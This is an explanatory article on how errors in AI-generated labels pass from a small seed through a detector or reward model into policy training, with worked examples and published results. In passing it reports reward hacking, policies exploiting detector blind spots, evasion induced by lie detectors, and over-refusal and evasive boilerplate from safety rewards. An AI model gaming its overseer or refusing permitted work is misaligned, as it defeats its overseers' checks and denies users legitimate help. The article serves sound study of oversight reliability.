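# How errors propagate when a small AI-labeled seed trains the overseer of later training

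## The pipeline and where errors enter it

A language model first learns to predict text. Then, in post-training, its developer rewards some kinds of answers and discourages others. A single training run can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, more than human experts can read, so developers have moved much of the judging to other AI models. Often a strong, expensive model judges a limited sample, and a cheaper model learns from that sample to judge the rest.

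The cheaper model learns from the strong model's labels, including the mistakes, and the final language model learns from the cheaper model. A mistake can disappear along the way, pass through unchanged, or grow, depending on what kind of mistake it is and the step at which it enters.

### From seed to policy

The strong model is the teacher. It uses instructions on what counts as a fault to label a sample of outputs. Each label is either faulty or good, a score, or a choice between two responses to the same prompt. The labeled sample is the seed.

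The seed trains the detector, the cheaper model that judges later outputs. A detector may be a classifier, which sorts text into classes, a probe, which is a very small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, or a reward model, which is typically a language model with a new final layer that returns a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the standard way to fit a reward model to comparisons. The method gives each response a score r and assumes that a labeler prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the seed as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

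The detector then runs on outputs that the teacher never labeled. It produces either rewards (one number per response) or preference pairs (two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected).

The last step trains the policy, the language model that all this is meant to improve. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on a fixed set of preference pairs. For each pair, DPO minimizes

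−log σ( β [ log π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] )

where π is the probability that the policy gives to a response, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. In words, the chosen response should gain more probability, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. The policy writes nothing new while this goes on.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes several new responses to each prompt and the detector scores them. Training then makes each response more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If all the responses get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, stress that in practice GRPO lets the policy explore,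 while DPO mostly does not. A policy that explores can come across outputs that the detector misjudges.

Reinforcement learning therefore usually includes a KL penalty, which increases as the output distribution of the policy π moves away from that of the reference model π₀. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference. Training maximizes expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference. The DPO loss follows from this objective, so its β is the same quantity.

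After that the cycle may repeat, with outputs of the new policy as material for a new seed.

### Why the teacher does not judge everything

Developers train an overseer on a small labeled seed mostly because labeling everything is expensive. As rules of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $2 to $5 for one human comparison and $0.20 to $0.50 for one by an AI judge, which agrees with humans 85 to 90% of the time. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons cost $200,000 to $500,000 with people and $20,000 to $50,000 with the AI judge. A developer can afford the AI judge once, but less easily for every training run. Some methods also need far more judgments than there are responses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and a group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs.

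The same pressure exists in deployed products. OpenAI reports in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that reasoning about safety took as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches, and that small, fast classifiers select what the more compute-intensive judge reviews. In training, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report in *Features as Rewards* that a probe's reward costs about one ninetieth as much as the AI grader it imitates, and Cundy and Gleave obtain expensive labels for only 5% of their examples.

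OpenAI also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which reason directly from a written policy. Even so, a detector is often the poorer judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats 68 to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons as good for a reward model. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a reward model's labels for preference pairs matched the human majority in 71.4% of cases. Not all of the remaining 28.6% is error, because people also disagree with one another about such pairs.

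### Constitutional AI and its successors

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people labeled the comparisons used to train the reward model. The Anthropic researchers instead used a language model to label comparisons for harm. They gave the model a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to pick the less harmful response. The probabilities it assigned to the two responses became the label. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI-labeled comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. The reward model then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning on about 1.28 million prompts, four times the total number of comparisons.

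When trained for too long, the policy began adding boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents the full chain from AI labels to reward model to policy. DeepSeek's general model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order. The developers averaged the four judgments, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and trained a reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs. They used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because they found that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking, in which the policy finds shortcuts that raise the score without improving the answers.

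DeepSeek's numbers also show that neither the seed nor the detector has to be small. The retained pairs alone took 264,000 teacher judgments. If the 400 training steps used 512 responses each, the batch size DeepSeek gives for an earlier stage, they produced about 205,000 responses, and the reward model graded only some of these because rule-based checks graded the reasoning tasks. The reward model has the same architecture as R1. Any saving in compute presumably came from reusing the reward model across trial runs and from having it return a number directly, whereas the teacher has to write out a verdict.

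The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used the pipeline for safety. Several Qwen models voted on whether texts were safe, and the team used a small set of human labels to guide how it combined the votes. The combined labels reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.9 on human-labeled validation data. The team trained a detector, Qwen3Guard, on 1.19 million examples, some of them labeled by humans. The detector's 4-billion-parameter version then supplied rewards for training the policy Qwen3-4B. With a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for anything else, the policy's safety rate outside its reasoning mode rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but its refusal rate also rose, from 12.9% to 96.6%. This could happen even if the detector made no mistakes, because a refusal counts as safe. To reduce refusals, the team added a second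 reward model for helpfulness and a penalty on refusing.

Other recent pipelines vary the ingredients:

- For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a project on story writing, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and similar models voted on which of two stories was better. Pairs with high agreement trained a reward model, and GRPO trained the storyteller on its scores.
- NVIDIA's reward model learned from existing preference data, much of it human, plus what *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes as a synthetic safety blend. AI labels can thus make up one part of a seed and be absent from the rest.
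- The developers of *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new labels at all. They took an open reward model off the shelf and let it score everything, which means that they also took over whatever errors its makers had left in it.

### Counting errors

Take an invented model, and suppose that 20% of its answers are faulty: 18% have a common fault, A, and 2% have a rare fault, B. The teacher flags 95% of the answers with fault A, 10% of those with fault B, and 3% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, that gives:

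| True state | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fault A (180) | 171 | 9 |
| Fault B (20) | 2 | 18 |
| Good (800) | 24 | 776 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of faulty outputs that get flagged (here 173 of 200, or 86.5%). The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of good outputs that get flagged (24 of 800, or 3%). Youden's index, J, is the TPR minus the FPR, here 0.835. A perfect judge has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and a detector with a J below 0 passes faulty outputs at a higher rate than good ones. The same measures apply to the teacher and the detector. A faulty output that the detector passes is an accepted error, because it enters the policy's training as if it were good.

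Papers differ on which class they call "positive". Cundy and Gleave use it for deceptive responses, while the Qwen team uses it for safe examples. If "positive" means good, the teacher in the table has a true positive rate of 97% (776 of 800) and a false positive rate of 13.5% (27 of 200). Both rates change with the convention, but the difference between them, J, is still 83.5, so J is the safer number to compare across papers.

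The teacher correctly flags 173 faulty answers and passes 776 good ones, for an overall accuracy of 94.9%. A judge that flagged nothing would score 80%. But the teacher misses 90% of fault B, which accounts for 18 of its 27 misses. For fault B alone, J is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, barely better than chance. Overall accuracy hardly reflects this, because a teacher that missed every case of B would still score 94.7%.

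Real detectors can differ in ways that their accuracy doesn't show. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that scored within a point of each other on three standard benchmarks (74.1 and 74.7 on one, 87.9 and 88.5 on another, 65.2 and 65.1 on the last). Each then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward climbed steadily in both runs, but in one the policy's quality collapsed. Nobody could have predicted the collapse from these benchmark scores, though a gap like fault B wasn't necessarily the cause.

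### Random and systematic label errors

A label error is random if it depends on nothing about the example except its true class. If the teacher's 24 false alarms fell on good answers by chance, the teacher would flag different answers when asked again. Asking about each answer several times helps against such errors. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a vote over several judgments raised the model's score on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0 to 89.6.

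A systematic label error recurs on examples of the same kind, so more votes from the same source will mostly repeat it. Human labelers make such errors too. Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmless of two responses, and they often picked the one that dodged the question. Bai and colleagues think this probably taught their earlier reward model to favor evasion. The assistants trained with that model gave evasive, canned replies to sensitive questions.

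Sometimes a developer can turn a systematic error into a random one. For example, a teacher may favor whichever response comes first. If the better response always came second, this would bias every label against it. *DeepSeek-R1* shuffled the responses so that the bias favors good and bad ones equally, and averaging reduces its effect. No similar fix works for fault B, because the teacher does not recognize the fault in any order. A blind spot is a kind of fault that a labeler or detector nearly always misses.

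To find a blind spot, a developer needs independent labels, meaning judgments from a source that does not share the teacher's errors, such as an expert or an executed test. Another AI judge may or may not qualify. The Qwen team deliberately avoided using Qwen3Guard to grade the policy it had been used to train. They used two other judges instead, WildGuard, which came from outside Qwen, and a version of Qwen3-235B, which belongs to the same family as a model that had helped label the training data. For the policy trained with the mixed reward, again outside its reasoning mode, the safety rate was 86.5% according to the Qwen judge and 98.1% according to WildGuard, so the Qwen judge was stricter. Without expert labels on those outputs, it's hard to say which judge was closer to the truth.

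### Where an error can enter

- The sample for the seed may hold too few cases of a rare fault: 500 answers from the invented model contain about ten with fault B.
- The instructions to the teacher may leave out a kind of fault or favor a bad habit such as evasion.
- The teacher may mislabel examples, at random or in a pattern.
- A filter that keeps only the examples on which several judgments agree may throw away the hard cases.
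- The detector may learn a cue that merely tends to accompany the label, such as the length of a response.
- The rule that turns the detector's scores into rewards or preference pairs may let through too many accepted errors or punish too many good answers.
- The policy may learn to produce the very outputs that the detector overrates.
- The policy's outputs may change so much during training that the detector has to judge text unlike anything in the seed.
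- A new round may start from a seed that the same teacher labels with the same blind spots.
- The judge in the final evaluation may share the teacher's errors and so report that all is well.

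## How to label the seed, and what random errors cost

A randomly drawn seed may contain no cases of a rare fault, even before the teacher labels anything. Suppose a developer draws 2,000 outputs at random and a fault occurs in 0.1% of all outputs. The seed will contain two cases on average, and it has a 13.5% chance (0.999²⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. For a 95% chance of including at least one case, the developer needs about 3,000 outputs (in general, 3 divided by the fault's frequency). But a detector learns very little from one case, and to get 30 on average the developer would have to label 30,000 outputs.

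The teacher's misses make the problem worse. In the invented model, fault B occurs in 2% of answers, so 2,000 random answers contain about 40 cases. The teacher flags 10% of them, so the detector learns from about 4 cases of B labeled "faulty" and about 36 labeled "good".

### Which examples to draw

With random sampling, the proportions in the seed match those in the model's outputs, apart from chance variation. Stratified sampling first divides the outputs into groups, such as topics or languages, and draws a set number from each. This guarantees that a small group is included in the seed, but only if the developer defined it as a group. Targeted sampling uses a keyword list, an older classifier or the detector itself to look for likely faults, and the teacher labels mostly those.

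Targeting distorts the seed's proportions. If half of the seed is faulty but only 20% of all outputs are, the odds of a fault are 1 to 1 in the seed and 1 to 4 overall. An output that the detector rates as 50% likely to be faulty then has only a 20% chance of being faulty, so the developer has to divide the detector's odds by four to correct this.

That is easy to fix, but it is harder to fix a selection that leaves out answers the seed needs. Suppose the developer runs the teacher over 1,000 answers from the invented model and keeps the 197 it flags, hoping for a seed that is rich in faults. Only 2 of those 197 have fault B, the fault that most needed finding, so the selection has cut that fault's share from 2% to 1%.

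Active learning automates targeting by having a classifier pick the unlabeled examples it is least sure about, or those that differ most from what it has seen, and retraining it once they are labeled. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tried four such methods for detecting hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. None reliably beat random sampling. They had already used a language model to cut 277,902 comments down to 25,974 about immigration, and they think this simple filter had made most of the useful selections. To check the filter, they gave 500 of the discarded comments to GPT-5.2, which found none about immigration. No person checked those comments, so an error common to both models could have gone unnoticed.

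### How many labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how accuracy grows with the number of labels. They fine-tuned Laya, a classifier with about 395 million parameters that answers questions such as which department should handle a message. A language model had written all the messages and labels. Laya's accuracy on new messages was 69.4% before fine-tuning, 74.3% with 143 labels, 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all 2,818, though the last 710 labels made no measurable difference.

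One task needed about 2 labels per answer option to come within five points of its final accuracy, and another needed 66. Real messages would probably need more, because the same generator wrote the training and test messages.

### What to ask the teacher

The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of teacher. Hakimi and colleagues compared asking whether a comment is hostile to immigrants with asking two separate questions, whether it refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. In the two-question version, a comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

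With the single question, GPT-5.2 tended to flag any comment that combined the topic of immigration with a negative tone. It flagged 28.7 percentage points more of the comments about welfare and economic competition than human annotators did. Splitting the question in two cut this gap to 0.7 points. It also helped people agree with one another, which they had barely done in a pilot with a single question. But the split left a systematic error on comments about border control, where GPT-5.2 still flagged 49 points more than the annotators did, about the same gap as before.

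### Confidence and abstention

The teacher can give a hard label, such as "faulty", or a soft one, such as "70% likely to be faulty". Most of the evidence on soft labels comes from human votes. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on either the majority vote or the full distribution of votes. Across three datasets, training on the full distribution gave equal or better accuracy and brought the classifiers' predictions 32% closer to the annotators' distribution, measured by KL divergence. They argue that where people legitimately disagree, the distribution is the correct training target.

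With only a few votes per example, the vote distribution is a crude estimate, since two votes can give just 0%, 50% or 100%. Image classifiers in Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), *Same Target, Different Basins*, did better in this situation when trained on the individual votes in turn instead of their average.

However, a teacher's probabilities are not equivalent to the votes of a crowd. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research in which the distributions from model annotators only partly matched human disagreement. Repeated answers from one model are also not equivalent to votes from several people. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated judgments of the same item as correlated, after a statistical model that assumed they were independent failed.

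The teacher can also abstain when it is unsure. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a detector can still do well on the skipped examples if they have enough correctly labeled neighbors and the detector usually gives neighbors the same label. This result does not cover a kind of fault that resembles nothing in the labeled examples.

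Abstaining also works only if the teacher is unsure about the labels it gets wrong. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, took labels from a language model with 7 billion parameters and replaced the least confident ones with human labels. On a task about political manifestos, the resulting classifier's accuracy stayed at about 71%. They then ran the model several times, with different examples in the prompt, and replaced the labels that changed. Accuracy rose to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% achieved with human labels alone. The two methods may have replaced different numbers of labels, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the model was often confident about labels that changed with the prompt.

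### What random errors cost

Write y = +1 for a faulty output and y = −1 for a good one, and suppose that the teacher flips each label with probability η, whatever the output is like. The average label for an output is then

(1 − η)·y + η·(−y) = (1 − 2η)·y

Every difference the detector could learn from shrinks to 1 − 2η times its true size. For example, if outputs with a certain phrase are faulty 40 percentage points more often than outputs without it, then at η = 20% the difference in the labels is only 24 points. The chance variation in the labels doesn't shrink with it. Averaging over n labels reduces that variation in proportion to 1/√n, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels to restore the original signal-to-noise ratio.

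| Flip rate η | Remaining signal | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

If the teacher flips labels at random at a rate η below 50%, a detector with enough labels reaches the same verdicts as one with a perfect teacher. This is because when an output is faulty with probability p, the teacher labels it as faulty with probability η + (1 − 2η)p, which is above one half exactly when p is.

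At realistic error rates, random errors modestly increase the number of labels needed. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's reasoning would reach the right answer, using training data labeled by GPT-4o mini. On a check of 1,000 samples, people agreed with 90.9% to 94.8% of its labels, depending on the dataset. If all the disagreements were random errors by GPT-4o mini, the project would have needed 25% to 50% more labels than with error-free labels.

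Khan and Misri tested the effect by replacing some of Laya's training labels at random. Replacing 10% lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error, while replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points and 40% by 8.7. With 20% of them wrong, the 2,818 labels were about as useful as 1,098 clean ones, a ratio of 2.6. This is close to the 2.8 in the table partly by luck, because the table assumes two classes, while some of Laya's questions have twelve options, so random errors are spread across many wrong answers. The same reasoning gives a ratio of 1.6 with twelve options and 2.0 with three, so the errors did more damage than the simple theory predicts. Each noisy result comes from a single training run, and Khan and Misri trust the 2.6 ratio only as an order of magnitude.

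Errors reduce accuracy much more when they concentrate on one wrong answer. Khan and Misri also moved 20% of the labels to whichever option clean models most often confused with the right one. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, and the 2,818 labels were only as useful as about 455 clean ones.

*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found that language models' labeling errors push examples toward particular classes, and that classifiers handle these errors less well than uniform noise. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared labels from Llama-3-70B with labels containing artificial random errors at a similar overall rate, and found that accuracy varied more between classes in Llama's labels.

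### Correcting for known error rates

Most teachers err more in one direction than the other. The invented teacher misses 13.5% of faulty answers but flags only 3% of good ones. Angluin and Laird introduced the model of random label errors in 1988, with a single flip rate. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues gave each class its own rate in *Learning with Noisy Labels* and showed how to train on such labels as if they were correct.

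Let ρ₊ be the share of faulty outputs that the teacher labels as good, and ρ₋ the share of good outputs that it labels as faulty. Let ℓ(faulty) and ℓ(good) be the detector's ordinary loss under each label. Training then uses these losses instead:

ℓ̃(faulty) = [ (1 − ρ₋)·ℓ(faulty) − ρ₊·ℓ(good) ] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

ℓ̃(good) = [ (1 − ρ₊)·ℓ(good) − ρ₋·ℓ(faulty) ] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

The denominator is the teacher's J, which is 0.835 for the invented teacher.

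Suppose an answer is faulty and the detector gives it a 90% chance of being faulty. With the usual logarithmic loss, ℓ(faulty) = −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and ℓ(good) = −ln 0.1 = 2.303. The corrected loss is −0.250 if the teacher labels the answer faulty, which happens 86.5% of the time, and 2.382 if the teacher labels it good, which happens 13.5% of the time. The average corrected loss is therefore 0.865 × (−0.250) + 0.135 × 2.382 = 0.105, exactly the loss from a perfect label.

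The correction increases the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1/J², or 1.4 here, because the main term in the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove grows in proportion to 1/J. The corrected loss can also be negative, and with the logarithmic loss it has no lower limit, so a flexible network can keep reducing it just by assigning ever more extreme probabilities to the answers that the teacher flagged.

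A simpler method is to train on the raw labels and move the threshold. If an answer is faulty with probability p, the teacher flags it with probability 0.03 + 0.835p. For p = 50% this gives 44.75%, so the detector should flag any answer that scores 44.75% or higher.

Both methods need the error rates, a requirement that *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in practice. Natarajan and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping those that do best in cross-validation. Both methods also assume that errors fall at random within each class. According to Lang and colleagues, this assumption does not fit a teacher that is itself a model, because such a teacher gets certain inputs wrong rather than having its labels corrupted by a random process.

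The correction fails on fault B because it uses the average miss rate of 13.5%, while the teacher misses 5% of fault A and 90% of fault B. On answers with fault B, the average corrected loss is 2.12 if the detector gives them a 90% chance of being faulty and 0.29 if it gives them a 10% chance, so training on the corrected loss would still teach the detector to pass fault B. A separate correction for fault B would have a J of 0.07 and need about 200 times as many labels, and the developer would first need to know which answers have fault B.

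*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few clean labels to estimate separate error rates for each example, then trains a reward model with those rates in the corrected loss. On a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the reward model's R², the share of the variation in the true labels that it explains, was −0.187 without correction, 0.100 with one error rate for all examples and 0.343 with separate rates. A negative R² is worse than always guessing the average. However, the label errors were artificial, with another reward model's scores determining how likely each label was to flip. That pattern may be easier to recover than a real teacher's mistakes.

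### Combining several labeling rules

A developer who lacks one accurate source of labels can combine several weak ones. In programmatic weak supervision, people write simple labeling rules, each of which votes on an example or abstains. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues wrote nine such rules for choosing the better of two responses in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024). On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences, the rule "prefer the longer response" decided 88.5% of pairs and was right in 52.4% of those. "Prefer the response with fewer offensive words" decided 1.3% of pairs and was right in 60% of those.

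A label model then estimates how accurate each rule is and weights its votes accordingly. It can do this without any correct labels, by looking at how often the rules agree. Suppose that good and faulty examples are equally common and that three rules are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time in both classes. Define a rule's edge as twice its accuracy minus 1, so that the edges are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the rules err independently, then for any two of them

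2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (edge of one) × (edge of the other)

The developer sees agreement rates of 62%, 56% and 54%, which give products of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The square of the first rule's edge is then 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, so its edge is either 0.6 or −0.6. The developer has to assume that most of the rules are better than chance to conclude that the edge is 0.6 and the accuracy 80%.

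The calculation works only if the rules err independently once the true label is fixed. If the third rule is just a copy of the second, with an accuracy of 70%, the two always agree, and the calculation estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of the first rule, which is actually the best, at 62%. Judges that all miss fault B cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because the calculation treats their agreement as evidence that they are right.

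*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI judges and reward models used to pick the best of many answers to a question. With weights fitted to the true labels, 33 judges picked a correct answer up to 11.2 points more often than with a plain average. To avoid needing all those labels, the paper's system, Weaver, drops the weakest judges and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree, plus a labeled sample of about 1%. The researchers then trained a detector with 400 million parameters on Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for judging by up to 99.97%.

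Weaver assumes that its judges err independently. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is often false. On data from the Weaver project, a 2015 estimator that relies on independence did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings. The paper also gives a test for dependence that needs no correct labels. The test takes the ratio of how three judges vary together to how two of them do. If the judges are independent, the ratio for a given third judge should be the same whichever two others it is paired with, so a ratio that varies shows dependence. FUSE adjusts the judges' cutoffs to make these ratios as equal as possible before it estimates the judges' accuracy.

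The choice of label model may matter less than this literature suggests. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which most ways of combining rules hardly beat a majority vote once a classifier was trained on the combined labels. In the example with independent rules, a majority vote is right 78.8% of the time and the best weighting is right 80% of the time. A small set of correct labels can also be used to set the weights. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) puts the number needed at hundreds to thousands, or a few hours of work for an in-house team. Hauptvogel and colleagues found that rule-based labels improved a reward model mainly when it had few original labels to learn from.

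### Labels from language models and from people

Lu and Smith used four datasets to train the same small classifier, RoBERTa, on human labels and on labels from two language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy and then macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Task | Human labels | 7B labeler | 3B labeler |
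|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.84 / 93.82 | 92.95 / 92.94 | 93.33 / 93.31 |
| Product categories | 96.26 / 96.23 | 92.74 / 92.88 | 66.05 / 66.62 |
| Political manifestos | 83.56 / 79.38 | 71.51 / 60.62 | 66.02 / 41.91 |
| Offensive tweets | 91.13 / 75.24 | 83.89 / 56.53 | 86.86 / 65.18 |

The source of the labels hardly mattered for film reviews. The larger labeler closed most of the gap on product categories but did worse than the smaller one on offensive tweets. Performance dropped most on rare classes. With the 7B labels, accuracy on the tweets fell by 7 points and macro F1 by 19, and a manual check found that both the labelers and the classifiers did consistently worse on the rare classes.

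More labels from the same model soon stopped helping. Lu and Smith explain that more labels reduce only one part of the classifier's expected error, the distance between what it has learned and the labeler's answers. The other part, the distance between the labeler's answers and the truth, stays the same.

Their labelers date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's teachers. In Hakimi and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2 did about as well as, or better than, classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels. The human labels cost $316, while a larger set of 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels cost $28. Three of the four classifiers trained on the larger set beat their human-trained versions by 0.024 to 0.045 in macro F1, and the fourth did slightly worse. The GPT-5.2 labels probably compared well partly because each human training label came from a single crowdworker,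 and these workers agreed with one another only moderately.

In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels had F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than those trained on the same number of AI labels. Using 7.6 times as many AI labels, which cost less than $0.70, narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

Classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident in their mistakes. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with a confidence above 90%. The share was 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5. Random errors have the opposite effect. Laya's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels, but 12.3 points below it after Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels at random. However, the wrong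 labels also distorted the step that calibrates Laya's confidence. The effects probably differ because a teacher that makes the same mistake every time produces no contradictory labels to lower a detector's confidence. If a developer sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers, they will miss more of the errors from an AI-labeled seed.

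## When the detector corrects its teacher and when it copies it

Lang and colleagues point out that a detector can learn its AI teacher's mistakes if those mistakes follow patterns. A flexible enough detector could fit every label in the seed, including the wrong ones, and end up copying the teacher.

The detector in the pipeline is what researchers call a student, a model trained on a teacher's labels. Often a student doesn't copy its teacher's errors, and it can get examples right that the teacher got wrong. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction, a pseudolabel being a label that comes from a model or a rule. They use the term coverage expansion for good results on examples that the teacher skipped.

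Whether the student corrects its teacher depends partly on how the student represents its input. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews by the crude rule that "incredible" means positive and "horrible" means negative. A student that sees only word counts can reproduce this rule exactly by giving large weights to those two words and none to the rest. It then repeats all the teacher's mistakes and can only guess when a review contains neither word. A different student might see embeddings from SentenceBERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. If the teacher mislabels a warm review that mentions a "horrible" villain, this student can hardly copy the mistake without also misjudging other warm reviews, most of which have the right label.

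### The expansion theorem

Lang and colleagues turn this idea into a bound on the student's error, using three definitions:

- The neighborhood of an example is the set of examples that count as similar to it, such as all fluent paraphrases of a text.
- A student is robust at an example if it gives the same label to that example and to all its neighbors. (A more general version of the theorem tolerates some exceptions.)
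- Expansion, written c, measures how well the teacher's correct labels surround its mistakes. Take any large group of correctly labeled examples that the student could get right. If the group contains 90% of the correctly labeled examples and c is 0.8, then at least 72% of the mislabeled examples have a neighbor in the group.

A robust student that is right about those 90% must also be right about the 72%, because neighbors get the same label.

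The theorem treats each true class separately. Let α be the share of the class that the teacher mislabels, which must be below one half. Then

student's error ≤ [2α/(1 − 2α)] · (share of examples where the student is not robust) + (share where it disagrees with the teacher) + α(1 − 1.5c)

Without expansion, the best general guarantee is the disagreement plus α, which covers the worst case, where the student keeps all the teacher's mistakes and adds its own. Expansion reduces α's contribution, which reaches zero at c = 2/3 and is negative above that. The remaining term accounts for examples on which the student is not robust. Its multiplier is 0.25 when the teacher mislabels 10% of the class and 4 when it mislabels 40%.

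For a fully robust student, the bound is lower than the teacher's error exactly when the disagreement is less than 1.5cα. Some disagreement is necessary for the student to correct the teacher, since a student that corrected all the teacher's mistakes would disagree with it on a fraction α of the examples.

### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on IMDb film reviews. The teacher counted the words "incredible" and "horrible" in each review and chose the label matching the more frequent word, abstaining on ties. The student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings. The researchers generated neighbors with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to estimate expansion.

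| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion (c) | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with teacher | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The bounds in the table come from a slightly tighter version of the theorem. For a fully robust student, the formula above gives 9% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones.

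For negative reviews, 1.5cα is 14%, more than the disagreement of 12%, so the theorem guarantees an improvement. For positive reviews it is 25%, less than the disagreement of 29%, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The teacher mislabeled a third of the positive reviews, and a smaller share of those mislabeled reviews had correctly labeled neighbors.

With only two classes, every disagreement with the teacher either fixes a mistake or spoils a correct label, so one can also work out how much of each the student did. On negative reviews, it fixed about 9.5 of the teacher's 11 percentage points of error and added 2.5. On positive reviews, it fixed about 13.5 of 33 points and added 15.5. These figures are approximate because the published results are the worst of five training runs and may come from different runs. They still suggest that the student did not simply copy the teacher on positive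 reviews, and that its changes there were wrong about as often as they were right.

The student mislabeled at most 16% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive reviews that the teacher skipped, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The theorem is more useful for explaining correction than for predicting it. Measuring c requires true labels, and developers use a teacher to avoid having to collect them. Finding the group with the worst expansion is also computationally intractable in general, so the researchers used a heuristic search. A rule based on two words also makes cruder mistakes than a modern language model.

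### Weak-to-strong generalization

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) reports the best-known experiments on students that surpass their teachers. The researchers trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller models. The paper's title is now the common name for the effect.

The pipeline usually has the opposite arrangement, with a strong teacher and a detector that takes little compute. But a detector like this, such as a probe, can still have a rich representation because it reads a large language model's activations.

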